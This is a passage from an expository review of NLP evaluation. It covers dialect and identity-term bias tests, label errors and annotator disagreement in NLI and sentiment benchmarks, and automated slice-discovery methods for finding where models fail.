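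These gaps are small, at one to three points. The checked version of SST-2 has only 592 sentences, so its score has a margin of error of about two points. Adding rewritten examples to the training data raised accuracy on the checked items to 93.2% for SST-2 and 83.3% for MNLI, without lowering accuracy on standard English.

Dialect features can contain the label cues described earlier. Ziems and colleagues added double negatives like "don't have no camera" to 625 MNLI hypotheses that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, and it then got 6.9% of them wrong. It answered "contradiction" in about two-thirds of these errors, compared with 38% of the errors after word substitutions. The added word is often "no", which is one of MNLI's cue words for contradiction. A model that relies on this cue will therefore make more mistakes on the writing of people whose grammar uses more negatives.

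A larger rule set covers more dialects. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote 189 rules for 50 dialects, based on an atlas in which linguists recorded how common each feature is. The rewriting program always applies a feature that is obligatory in a dialect, and applies a rare one 30% of the time. They tested question answering, translation and database queries. Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, applied the rules to GLUE and tested a RoBERTa model trained on standard English:

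| Version of MNLI | Accuracy (%) | Gap from standard English (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.2 | – |
| Nigerian | 84.3 | 2.9 |
| African American | 83.7 | 3.5 |
| Indian | 82.6 | 4.6 |
| Singaporean | 81.4 | 5.8 |

On SST-2, the same method gave scores between 90.9% and 92.2% for the four dialects. Sentiment in these sentences may depend mostly on vocabulary, which the new rules change little.

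For African American English, the drop on MNLI was 0.8 points with the first set of rules and 3.5 with the second. The two experiments trained RoBERTa differently, but much of the difference probably comes from which rules were used and how often they apply, so neither figure is a fixed property of the dialect.

### Does rewritten text stand in for real speakers?

The rules mostly produce acceptable grammar. In VALUE, at least two of three speakers accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes, depending on the rule. Applying many rules at once is less reliable. Indian English speakers accepted only about two-thirds of the questions that Multi-VALUE rewrote, partly because the program uses more dialect features than most people do.

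Ziems and colleagues had speakers correct the rejected questions, then compared BERT's scores on both versions. BERT's F1 score was 77.2 on standard English, 70.8 on the rewritten Indian English and 72.3 on the corrected version, so the rules exaggerated the drop by about a third. Ziems and colleagues conclude that scores on rewritten text are a lower bound on performance for real dialect. The earlier VALUE results don't fit this, since RoBERTa scored slightly lower on the checked items than on the rewritten ones.

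Even the checked items began as standard English sentences. Applying a rule can drop a verb ending, but it can't add the local references, slang and subjects that a speaker would choose. The spelling may also be wrong, because linguists usually study dialects through speech. Some of the Atlanta speakers objected to the spelling "dey" for "there are", which the team had taken from the linguistics literature.

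Rewritten benchmarks are therefore good tests of whether grammar alone causes errors, and for RoBERTa it causes a few. They give a poor estimate of the total gap for a group of writers. BESSTIE uses text that people actually wrote, but it can't show how much of the gap it measures comes from dialect.

### Sentences that differ only in a name or a noun

The best-known test for gaps by whom a text mentions is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) introduced in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. It has 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with (person) was (emotion word)". The "(person)" slot holds either a noun phrase, such as "my mom" or "my dad", or one of 40 first names, half associated with African Americans and half with European Americans. The corpus is an invariance test, like those of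 Ribeiro and colleagues.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the test as part of a competition on analysing tweets. Fifty teams submitted 219 systems that scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly a text expressed anger, fear, joy, sadness or positive feeling. The teams also had to run their systems on a second set of sentences without knowing its purpose. For gender, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores per system. For race, they compared the average score for African American names with the average for European American names in each of 144 sentence patterns.

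More than three-quarters of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender or race, and differences by race were more common than differences by gender. The average shift was less than 0.03, although the largest reached 0.34. If a classifier's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.03 would change the label of about 3% of texts, and a shift of 0.34 would change about a third.

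A system that passes this test may still be unreliable. Of the 46 systems that scored anger, 21 gave higher scores to sentences about women, 13 gave higher scores to sentences about men, and 12 showed no significant difference. In the two groups with a significant difference, the average shifts in either direction were below 0.02. In the 12 systems that passed, changing the gender moved scores by an average of about 0.04, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. The test detects only differences in a consistent direction, so it misses systems whose scores change erratically with gender.

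Null results from other kinds of tests also have limits. Goel and colleagues found that Salesforce's sentiment system was no less accurate than average on texts containing any of nine identity words. They did not test whether swapping those words changed the scores, so the scores could still have shifted without changing enough labels to lower accuracy. With 200 texts and 85% accuracy, the margin of error is about five points, which is more than the effect of a typical shift in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results. The result also does not show how accurate the system is for writers from those groups, who may never use the words. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also say that their study does not examine accuracy on text by people of different races or genders.

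### Mentions of disability

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with each of 56 phrases for people with disabilities (*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, 2020). They tested a Google sentiment model and Perspective, which rates a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Perspective scored "I am a person" 0.08, "I am a tall person" 0.03 and "I am a deaf person" 0.44.

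Across the 1,000 sentences, phrases that disability guidelines recommend raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.007, and phrases they advise against raised it by 0.057. The larger increase may not be an error, because "an insane person" is often an insult and a model should perhaps give it a higher toxicity score, whereas "a person with depression" is a neutral description. Although the average for recommended phrases is small, the shifts were larger for some types of disability. Hutchinson and colleagues report a similar mixture of desirable and undesirable associations for the sentiment model.

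Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, wrote 1,126 test sentences and found that mentioning disability made scores much more negative in all four sentiment tools they tested: TextBlob, VADER, Google's service and a small version of BERT. *Automated Ableism* (2023) reports significant bias in four commercial sentiment services, which rated sentences as negative merely because they contained terms for disability.

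The training data is a likely explanation. In a large set of online comments that Hutchinson and colleagues examined, people had labelled 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words about homelessness, guns and drugs were also unusually common in the comments on mental illness. A model trained on such text can learn to treat any mention of mental illness as negative.

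When a model misjudges texts that mention a group, it can also perform worse on texts written by that group. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that people with disabilities are more likely to write about disability. If a model scores texts that mention disability too low, it will make more errors on these writers' texts, even if it has no trouble with their grammar or vocabulary.

### Inference in another language

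Comparing languages raises the same problem as comparing dialects. Most inference benchmarks outside English are translations of English ones, which keeps the content the same across languages. But translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than text originally written in the language, and it keeps some of the structure of the original. A lower score on a translated benchmark therefore may not accurately measure how much worse a model is in the second language. For example, a model can do well on translated Hebrew and still have difficulty with Hebrew as people write it.

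Keinan and Tsarfaty tested Gemma 4 31B on a Hebrew translation of MNLI, prompting it without examples, and it had an F1 score of 0.863. This is similar to RoBERTa's scores of 84% to 87% on the English original in the two dialect experiments, so the translated test alone shows little sign of difficulty with Hebrew.

Keinan and Tsarfaty's own benchmark, made from existing Hebrew datasets, is a better test of native text. On a sample of 315 items, two Hebrew speakers had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.89 against its labels. Two 2026 models scored lower, with 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.73 for GPT-5.4 mini, though the gap between Gemini and the lower-scoring speaker could be due to chance. Both models are lightweight, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. No matching English test exists to show whether the models do worse because of Hebrew or because the items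 are hard.

Keinan and Tsarfaty also fine-tuned six language models on 15,000 translated items and tested them on the native ones. The three models with the lowest initial scores improved by 0.01 to 0.19 on average. The three strongest lost between 0.26 and 0.29, mostly because they labeled 59% to 75% of neutral items as contradictions, up from 2% to 3% before the training.

Translation may not be the main cause. The native benchmark takes its neutral hypotheses from other documents, whereas MNLI's workers wrote theirs for the premise, so the two datasets draw the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" differently. Training on the translated MNLI raised scores by 0.20 on its own test set but by only 0.07 on a second translated benchmark. Even two translated benchmarks in the same language are therefore poor substitutes for each other, and a difference between an English score and a Hebrew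 one can reflect how people built the datasets as much as how well a model knows the language.

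## Apparent gaps caused by wrong or disputed labels

Researchers measure a gap by comparing a model's answers with the gold labels, so bad labels in one subgroup can make the model look weak there. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng et al., 2024) distinguishes label errors from human label variation. A label error occurs when an annotator chooses a label for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions or clicking the wrong button. In human label variation, annotators disagree but each has a valid reason.

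### How labels limit a score

Suppose 200 sentences in a benchmark contain an idiom, and 30 of their gold labels (15%) are wrong. A model that classifies every sentence correctly will score 85% on these sentences, because its answers won't match the 30 wrong labels. If only 3% of the other labels are wrong, the same model will score 97% on the rest of the benchmark. The sentences with idioms will then appear to be 12 points harder, although the model made no mistakes. A flawed model could score above 85% on them if it had learned the annotators' mistakes from the training data.

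Disagreement among annotators can lower a model's score even when no label is wrong. Suppose 60% of people would label an item neutral and 40% would label it entailment. The majority label from five people will then be entailment 32% of the time. On a slice of such items, a model that always gives the more popular answer scores 68%. The majority label from a second panel of five would match the first panel's on 57% of the items.

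*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes labelling error to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and momentary slips caused by things like tiredness. Adding annotators averages out slips and personal tendencies, but it does not help when an item misleads most readers.

### Wrong labels in sentiment test sets

Barnes and colleagues trained four sentiment classifiers and examined the 1,113 test sentences that all four misclassified. They judged 277 of the gold labels, about a quarter, to be clearly wrong, not counting labels that were wrong only about strength, such as "positive" for a strongly positive sentence. They removed those 277 sentences, and the difference between their counts before and after gives the number removed from each dataset.

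| Dataset | Missed by all four | Wrong gold label | Share of the missed sentences | Share of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 452 | 91 | 20% | 4.1% |
| SemEval tweets | 249 | 98 | 39% | 4.2% |
| Thelwall social media posts | 215 | 42 | 20% | 3.3% |
| Täckström product reviews | 129 | 34 | 26% | 4.6% |
| MPQA news | 39 | 6 | 15% | 2.6% |
| OpeNER hotel reviews | 29 | 6 | 21% | 1.7% |

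Wrong labels are much more common among the missed sentences than in the test sets as a whole. This is expected, because a wrong label turns a correct answer into an apparent error. If a model were perfect, every recorded error would come from a wrong label. A strong model's errors on a slice will therefore include many wrong labels, even if wrong labels are no more common in that slice than in the rest of the benchmark.

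The last column varies by only three points across the six datasets, so these wrong labels could explain at most about three points of any gap between their domains. Correcting all 91 wrong labels in the treebank could raise BERT's five-class score of 53.0% by at most four points. The true number of wrong labels is probably higher, because Barnes and colleagues checked only sentences that every classifier got wrong.

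Whether a sentiment label is wrong can also depend on what the annotator saw. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) describes relabelling posts using other posts by the same user. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Phi-4 scored between 77% and 78% against the original sentiment labels, and higher against the new ones. Some of the original labels may have been reasonable readings of the post alone.

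### Lasting disagreement about inference

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement about inference comes only from careless annotators. If it did, ratings would cluster around one answer as more people took part. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

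For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. The first used a single bell curve, representing one shared answer plus noise, while the second could combine several curves, one for each group of raters with a different opinion. Most pairs had one consensus answer, but in 20% of them the second model gave more than a fifth of the weight to another group. When the two models differed, the second usually predicted the held-out ratings better. Raters were split, for example, on whether "swatting" something implies using force.

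More context did not settle the disagreements. In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people two words, then the sentences containing them, then a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Tiredness from reading longer texts could explain some of this increase. But the ratings also split into distinct groups more often with sentences than with single words, which random inattention should not cause.

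In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items, as well as items from a third task. For SNLI and MNLI, they used only development items on which exactly three of the five original labels agreed, which is about 16% of MNLI's matched development set. Workers had to pass an entry test, and one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer.

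The new votes show that a three-to-two split can mean quite different things:

| Premise, shortened | Hypothesis | Original votes | New votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman wearing headphones sits on a bench. | A woman is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols. | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols. | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |
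| A person is gliding with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

The first two gold labels were probably wrong, and votes from 100 people were enough to show it. No label received a majority for the parachute item, and more votes are unlikely to produce a stable one.

The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the relabeled SNLI items and 32% of the relabeled MNLI items, or about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. Any wrong labels among the items that Nie and colleagues did not relabel would raise the latter two figures, but errors should be rarer there because at least four of the five original annotators agreed on each label.

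Fine-tuned encoders were about 90% accurate on the ChaosNLI items where annotators agreed most and about 50% accurate on those where they agreed least. A slice with many disputed items will therefore have a low score, whatever property defines the slice.

### Do better labels raise the scores of large models?

Madaan and colleagues ran an early test of this on large language models by reading 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong. They found at least some ambiguity in every one. In one item, the premise is about annexing Cuba and includes the remark "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexation a great idea. The gold label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators.

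The 40 errors that Madaan and colleagues examined can't show how much more ambiguous the model's errors are than the rest of MNLI, because they did not examine the model's correct answers in the same way. They print one item that the model got right even though most of the 100 annotators did not choose the gold label. They also do not say how they chose the 40 errors, and the examples they print come from ChaosNLI, which contains only items that had already divided annotators.

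Their second test compares accuracy on the original labels with accuracy on ChaosNLI's majority labels. The next table combines some of their results with those of Nie and colleagues, who had a new group of people label 200 items from each dataset.

| | MNLI items, old labels (%) | MNLI items, new labels (%) | SNLI items, old labels (%) | SNLI items, new labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human panel | 66 | 86 | 77.5 | 94 |
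| RoBERTa, large, fine-tuned | 67.4 | 63.5 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| BERT, large, fine-tuned | 61.2 | 56.9 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 | 51.5 | 63.1 | 64.3 |

The new MNLI labels raised Llama 3.1 405B's score by almost six points, so some of its apparent errors came from the original labels. It still scored 16 points below the human panel. Mixtral's score fell, so better labels do not raise every prompted model's score.

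The encoders' MNLI scores also fell. RoBERTa seems to do as well as people on these items with the old labels but is 22 points behind with the new ones, so the bad labels had hidden a weakness in the model. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had seen a similar drop in BERT, which agreed with 82% of the original labels in their MNLI sample but only 69% of their new ones. That sample had just 100 items, and they had to convert slider positions into three labels. A likely explanation for both drops is that encoders learn the labeling habits of MNLI's original workers, including some that most other people don't share.

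Wrong labels probably explain only a small part of low scores on clean MNLI, such as Grok 4.7's 71.8%. ChaosNLI changed about 5% of the development labels, so those corrections could raise a score by about five points at most. The rest of the shortfall may come from the particular way MNLI workers used "neutral", which could also affect items where all five workers agreed.

### Separating errors from disagreement

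Vote counts can't always distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion, because seven people out of 100 may have a good reason for their answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore had four people with training in linguistics label 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI items and write a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, each of the four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

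One premise states that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as five or six cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "entailment", but all four annotators later rejected the explanation for it. Two chose "neutral" because the premise gives no upper limit, and all four accepted this reasoning. The fourth chose "contradiction" but later rejected their own explanation, although two of the others accepted it. The method counts "contradiction" as an error here, so its results depend heavily on whether annotators change their minds about their own labels.

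Counting each label once per item, the four annotators gave 878 labels to the 500 items, and 129 of these (15%) were errors by this definition. After the errors were removed, the items had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement remained. The 15% describes new labels from individual annotators on items chosen for disagreement, so it is not an estimate of how many of MNLI's gold labels are wrong.

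GPT-4 could find some of these errors when it had the human explanations. Of the 100 labels it rated most suspicious, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking and 47 for a ranking by the other annotators' judgments. A follow-up, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), had language models write the explanations as well as judge them. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, found 31 errors in its top 100.

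Zuo and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the VariErr labels to predict how ChaosNLI's annotators would vote. Removing the errors that people identified lowered RoBERTa's F1 score from 0.62 to 0.61, while removing those that a language model identified raised it to as much as 0.68. But removing the model-identified errors usually made the distribution of predicted labels match the distribution of votes slightly less closely. The removed labels may therefore have included some reasonable minority opinions.

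### Gaps that labels cannot explain

Disputed labels are a poor explanation for failures on simple template sentences. Nobody would seriously label CheckList's sentence about the plane as negative, but BERT usually did. Disputed labels are also a poor explanation for failures on HANS, where three linguists averaged 97%. The neutral-sentence tests are misleading because the model has no neutral class, not because the labels are bad. But a wrong label on a template carries over to every sentence generated from it, so testers should have people check each template.

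Ordinary MNLI items are less clear-cut, but the success of group DRO showed that bad labels did not cause most of BERT's gap on the worst group. The share of disputed items supports the same conclusion. The smaller version of BERT scores about 84% on MNLI as a whole and 60% on ChaosNLI's MNLI items, which implies about 89% on the rest. Disputed items would have to make up about three-quarters of a slice, instead of the usual 16%, to lower its score by as much as the worst-group gap. Bad labels could explain the 3.7 points that remained after group DRO.

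Negation also seems to be a minor cause of disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used software to find words in ChaosNLI's hypotheses that change what a sentence implies, such as "not", "few", "most" and "only". Hypotheses with these words drew somewhat more disagreement, but this result was sensitive to the software's mistakes. About one in nine of the hypotheses it flagged contained no such word. Grammatical features of this kind explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement between items.

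Choi also used the VariErr judgments, which were available for 498 of the items, and found no detectable difference in the share of errors between hypotheses with and without these words. Items without these words can also be very divisive. Given the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis that some offices are very unhelpful, annotators split 25 for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. Because all these items had already divided the original annotators, Choi's results don't show whether negation makes an item more likely to be disputed in the first place.

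### Checking a slice

A researcher who finds a low score on a slice can test whether the labels are responsible:

1. Draw a random sample from the slice and another from the rest of the benchmark, including items the model got right.
2. Have several people label both samples without seeing the gold labels or the model's answers. Ask them for reasons, and let them mark an item as having more than one defensible answer.
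3. Sort the items into those whose label holds up, those whose label is clearly wrong, and those that remain disputed.
4. Correct the wrong labels and recompute the model's accuracy on both samples, with and without the disputed items.
5. Measure human accuracy on both samples, using people who did not help to set the labels.

If the gap disappears after the labels are corrected and the disputed items are excluded, the labels probably caused it. If people score 95% on the undisputed items in the slice and the model scores 65%, the model's errors are the cause. The sample must be large enough to tell these cases apart. With 150 undisputed items and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is still about six points.

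The first step includes answers marked correct because checking only the errors biases the result in the model's favour. Suppose a model's answers match the labels on 160 of 200 items, and a check of the other 40 finds 12 where the label was wrong and the model was right. Correcting those 12 labels raises its score from 80% to 86%. But if the model also matched wrong labels on eight of the 160, its true accuracy is 82%.

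*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) looked for label errors in TRUE, a collection of datasets about whether one text is consistent with another. Experts relabelled items on which language models disagreed with the original labels, and found errors in every dataset they examined. This method is efficient but misses bad labels that the models agree with, so the paper treats its error counts as a minimum.

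Even careful reviewers do not always agree on which items are ambiguous. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers with training in logic check part of FOLIO, an inference benchmark that also gives each sentence as a logical formula. They reported that 8.4% of the inference labels were wrong, and that the reviewers initially disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous in 10% of cases. Labels that a program derived from the original formulas differed from the official labels 18% of the time, mostly because the formulas were wrong. Automatic checks can suggest which labels to review, but people still have to decide which ones to change.

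Leaving out disputed items can also remove the sentences a slice was meant to test, such as those that depend on what a speaker implies. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, as well as Nie and colleagues, recommend comparing a model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers instead. A model that gave "entailment" and "neutral" equal probability on the parachute item would get full credit. When Madaan and colleagues made this comparison, larger models came closer to the human distribution than smaller ones, but the answers of two groups of people were still much closer to each other than any model's were to people's.

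## Finding failing slices that nobody has named

Researchers found nearly all the gaps described so far by testing for ones they already suspected. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, tested negation words because earlier work had linked those words to contradictions. A model may also fail on a kind of text that nobody thinks to test. Barnes and colleagues started from the errors instead, reading 836 of them to find out what they had in common, but few teams can do that for every new model.

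Slice discovery uses software to search for such groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two requirements for a discovered slice. The model must have a high error rate on it, and its examples must share a property that a person can recognise and describe. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since the set of all errors has 0% accuracy and the set of all dentist reviews is easy to describe. A slice without a description is of little use because nobody can collect more texts like it or warn users about it.

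### Searching columns and writing queries

The search is simplest when the data come with labelled columns. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduces Slice Finder, which tries combinations of column values. They tested it on a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates. Slice Finder starts with single conditions such as "education = doctorate" and adds others only when needed, because slices with fewer conditions are usually larger and easier to understand. It reports a slice if the loss is significantly higher than on the rest of the data and the difference is large compared with the usual spread of losses.

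When a search defines a slice by conditions on a table's columns, those conditions also describe the slice. But a sentence in SST-2 has no columns apart from its label. Researchers can add columns for length, negation or topic, though the search will still miss any property without a column.

Query tools let a user define slices of text directly. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) designed a query language that can refer to the words, grammar and named entities in a text, and to the model's answer. They wanted to replace the usual practice of reading a small sample of errors. In ten papers they surveyed, the samples contained 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

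The main example comes from question answering. Four of the ten experts in the user study suspected that a model called BiDAF was easily distracted by names or numbers of the same type as the right answer. A query found 192 errors consistent with this, 5.7% of all the model's errors. But BiDAF's answer was exactly right for 80% of questions about a named entity, and for 79% when the passage also contained another entity of the same type. Looking only at the errors would not have shown that the distractors hardly lowered accuracy.

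Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a "#". The model gave the right answer in 48% of cases, a different wrong answer in 29%, and the "#" in the rest. Distractors therefore seem to cause about half of these errors, even though passages that contain them are not much harder on average.

Precise queries also make an analysis repeatable. When the experts tried to reproduce an error category from its published description, the groups they produced contained between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors. But Errudite's users still have to think of the property themselves.

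### Clustering errors by meaning

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, needs neither columns nor a suspicion. It has three steps.

1. A pretrained network converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for examples with similar content.
2. A clustering program sorts the examples into slices using the embedding, the gold label and the model's prediction.
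3. The program compares each slice with a list of thousands of phrases and picks the one that fits best.

The second step assumes that each slice has a typical embedding, a typical mix of gold labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program looks for the slices that make the data most probable, by maximizing

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embeddingᵢ | slice j) × P(labelᵢ | slice j)^γ × P(predictionᵢ | slice j)^γ

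where i runs over the examples and j over the slices. It starts with rough slices, calculates how likely each example is to belong to each one, adjusts the slices to fit, and repeats.

Suppose a classifier calls 40 positive reviews of long novels negative. Clustering by embedding alone would group them with all the other reviews of novels, most of which the classifier gets right. Clustering by label and prediction alone would group them with every other positive review it calls negative. Clustering by embedding, label and prediction together can separate the 40 from both groups. The number γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. A high value gives slices with one type of error but mixed content, and a low value does the opposite.

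For the third step, Domino uses embeddings that place images and phrases in the same space. It averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and chooses the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result. Without the subtraction, it might describe every slice of car photographs as "car".

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases in which a trained or simulated model did badly on a known slice. Domino recovered 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, so the result is only weak evidence of how well Domino works on text. On photographs, when the model's weakness came from a feature that correlated with the label, as negation words do in MNLI, Domino did worse than simply sorting examples by their combination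 of gold label and prediction.

### A benchmark for text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapts this approach to text. Its method, Edisa, replaces the gold label with an error distance, the difference between the correct probabilities and the model's. If a model gives a positive review a 10% chance of being positive, the distance is 0.9 for "positive" and −0.9 for "negative". With a 45% chance, it is 0.55 and −0.55. Edisa can therefore separate confident mistakes from near misses. To describe a slice, software checks which of 38 features, such as length, negation or comparison, are unusually common in it.

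Their benchmark, DEIM, tests three uses of slice discovery on nine datasets, including SST-2 and MNLI. The first use is predicting errors. The method learns slices from labelled data, then flags new examples that fall into the failing slices. Its score is the share of flagged examples that the model got wrong. The table compares Edisa with picking the same number of examples on which the model was least confident. ELECTRA is another encoder from the same period as BERT and RoBERTa.

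| Dataset and model | Examples flagged by Edisa | Edisa: share wrong (%) | Least confident: share wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 27 | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 24 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| SST-2, ELECTRA | 36 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| MNLI, BERT | 530 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 441 | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| MNLI, ELECTRA | 110 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Edisa leads by one or two sentences per model on SST-2 and has no lead on MNLI, but it beat Domino in all six rows. The models were also unusually weak. BERT got about 35% of randomly chosen MNLI items wrong, whereas the larger BERT usually gets about 14% wrong. A stronger model makes fewer errors from which to learn slices.

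The second use is explanation. Hua and colleagues mixed errors that shared a known feature with random examples and checked whether their method, Edisa, grouped those errors together. Its average F1 score, out of 100, was about 10 on SST-2 and 12 on MNLI, slightly above Domino's. The clearest slices they describe come from CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where the model accepted sentences with misused prepositions such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on."

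The third use is improving the model's results. Leaving out the flagged examples raised BERT's accuracy on the rest by 0.9 points on SST-2 and 1.5 points on MNLI. Changing its answers to the flagged examples barely raised accuracy on either dataset, which is unsurprising because many of those answers were already right.

### Sentiment slices that emerged

Other studies have produced slices of reviews with recognisable subjects. *The Spotlight*, by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), describes a method that searches a model's internal representations for regions with high average loss. For text, each region must cover about 5% of the data, so the search cannot settle on a few outliers. The team applied the method to 20,000 Amazon reviews, using a DistilBERT model (a small version of BERT) fine-tuned on SST-2.

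The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. This failure is easy to overlook when testing an English classifier. The second region contained long-winded reviews of novels, and the third contained reviews that mentioned customer service, such as returns. The team could not easily see these patterns by reading the reviews and had to list the words that were unusually common in each region. Sorting the reviews by loss alone mostly turned up mislabeled reviews, such as one that called a CD "a waste of money" but gave it four or five stars.

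*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to name the slices. The tool clusters the reviews with the highest loss, roughly the top 1% or 2%, by the classifier's internal representations. GPT-3 then generates a short label for each cluster. Large clusters got vague labels such as "restaurant reviews", so the team split them until each had fewer than 25 reviews. They set aside the labels that were still vague and measured accuracy on every review in the evaluation set that matched a more specific label.

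The table gives some of their results. The last column, calculated from the sizes and accuracies, shows how many errors each group has and how many it would have at the model's overall accuracy.

| Dataset, model and overall accuracy | Label | Reviews | Accuracy (%) | Errors: actual / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, ALBERT, 95% | Club reviews | 574 | 90 | 57 / 29 |
| | Movie theater reviews | 231 | 85 | 35 / 12 |
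| | Dentist reviews | 69 | 88 | 8 / 3 |
| | Frozen custard reviews | 37 | 83 | 6 / 2 |
| | Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72 | 3 / 1 |
| Amazon, DistilBERT, 89% | Eragon book reviews | 28 | 67 | 9 / 3 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT, 86% | Movies with "stranger" in the title | 121 | 76 | 29 / 17 |

The group with the largest gap on Yelp, waterfront businesses, has only three errors. A group of 11 reviews with no special difficulty would have at least three errors about 1.5% of the time, so one such group among a few dozen would not be surprising. The group labels also don't explain the errors. A title containing "stranger" should not make a review hard to classify, and the reviews may share some other difficulty. Some groups, with labels such as "terrible food", contained reviews that the model had classified correctly but whose gold labels were wrong.

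One pattern in the Yelp errors has a plausible explanation. When exploring the errors on screen, Rajani and colleagues found a group of reviews by customers who had expected a bad experience and had a good one. CheckList's sentence about the plane has the same kind of reversal, but this one appeared in a model's errors on real reviews, without anyone writing a template for it.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

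A cluster becomes useful only when someone describes it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. The students saw 40 slices from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and 20 groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. For each slice or group, a student looked at 20 images and wrote down where the model seemed to fail, such as "broccoli on pizza".

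The researchers then found other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model detected the object at least 20 percentage points less often in those images than in typical images of the same object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

| Source of the 20 images | Correct descriptions (%) |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 |
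| Random errors | 35 |
| All | 51 |

For the two algorithms together, 61% of the descriptions were correct. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

Even when a student's description fitted at least 15 of a slice's 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the algorithms' slices overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a description can fit the images and still be wrong because the algorithms look for errors. An algorithm may pick out the snowy photographs that a model got wrong and leave out the many it got right, so snow looks like the cause. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices.

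People can scan 20 photographs much faster than 20 reviews, so descriptions of text slices may be even less reliable, but this study can't show whether they are.

A person can also help with the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) considers methods that choose which examples a person should mark as inside or outside a slice, and then learn to classify the rest. This reduces the labelling needed, but the person must already have some idea of what the slice is.

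### Comparing two language models

Edisa works only with encoders and classification tasks, as *CASPER* (2026) notes in a review of these methods. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) extended slice discovery to models that generate text. Generated text has no single right answer to compare with, so they looked for contexts in which one model predicts the next word better than another.

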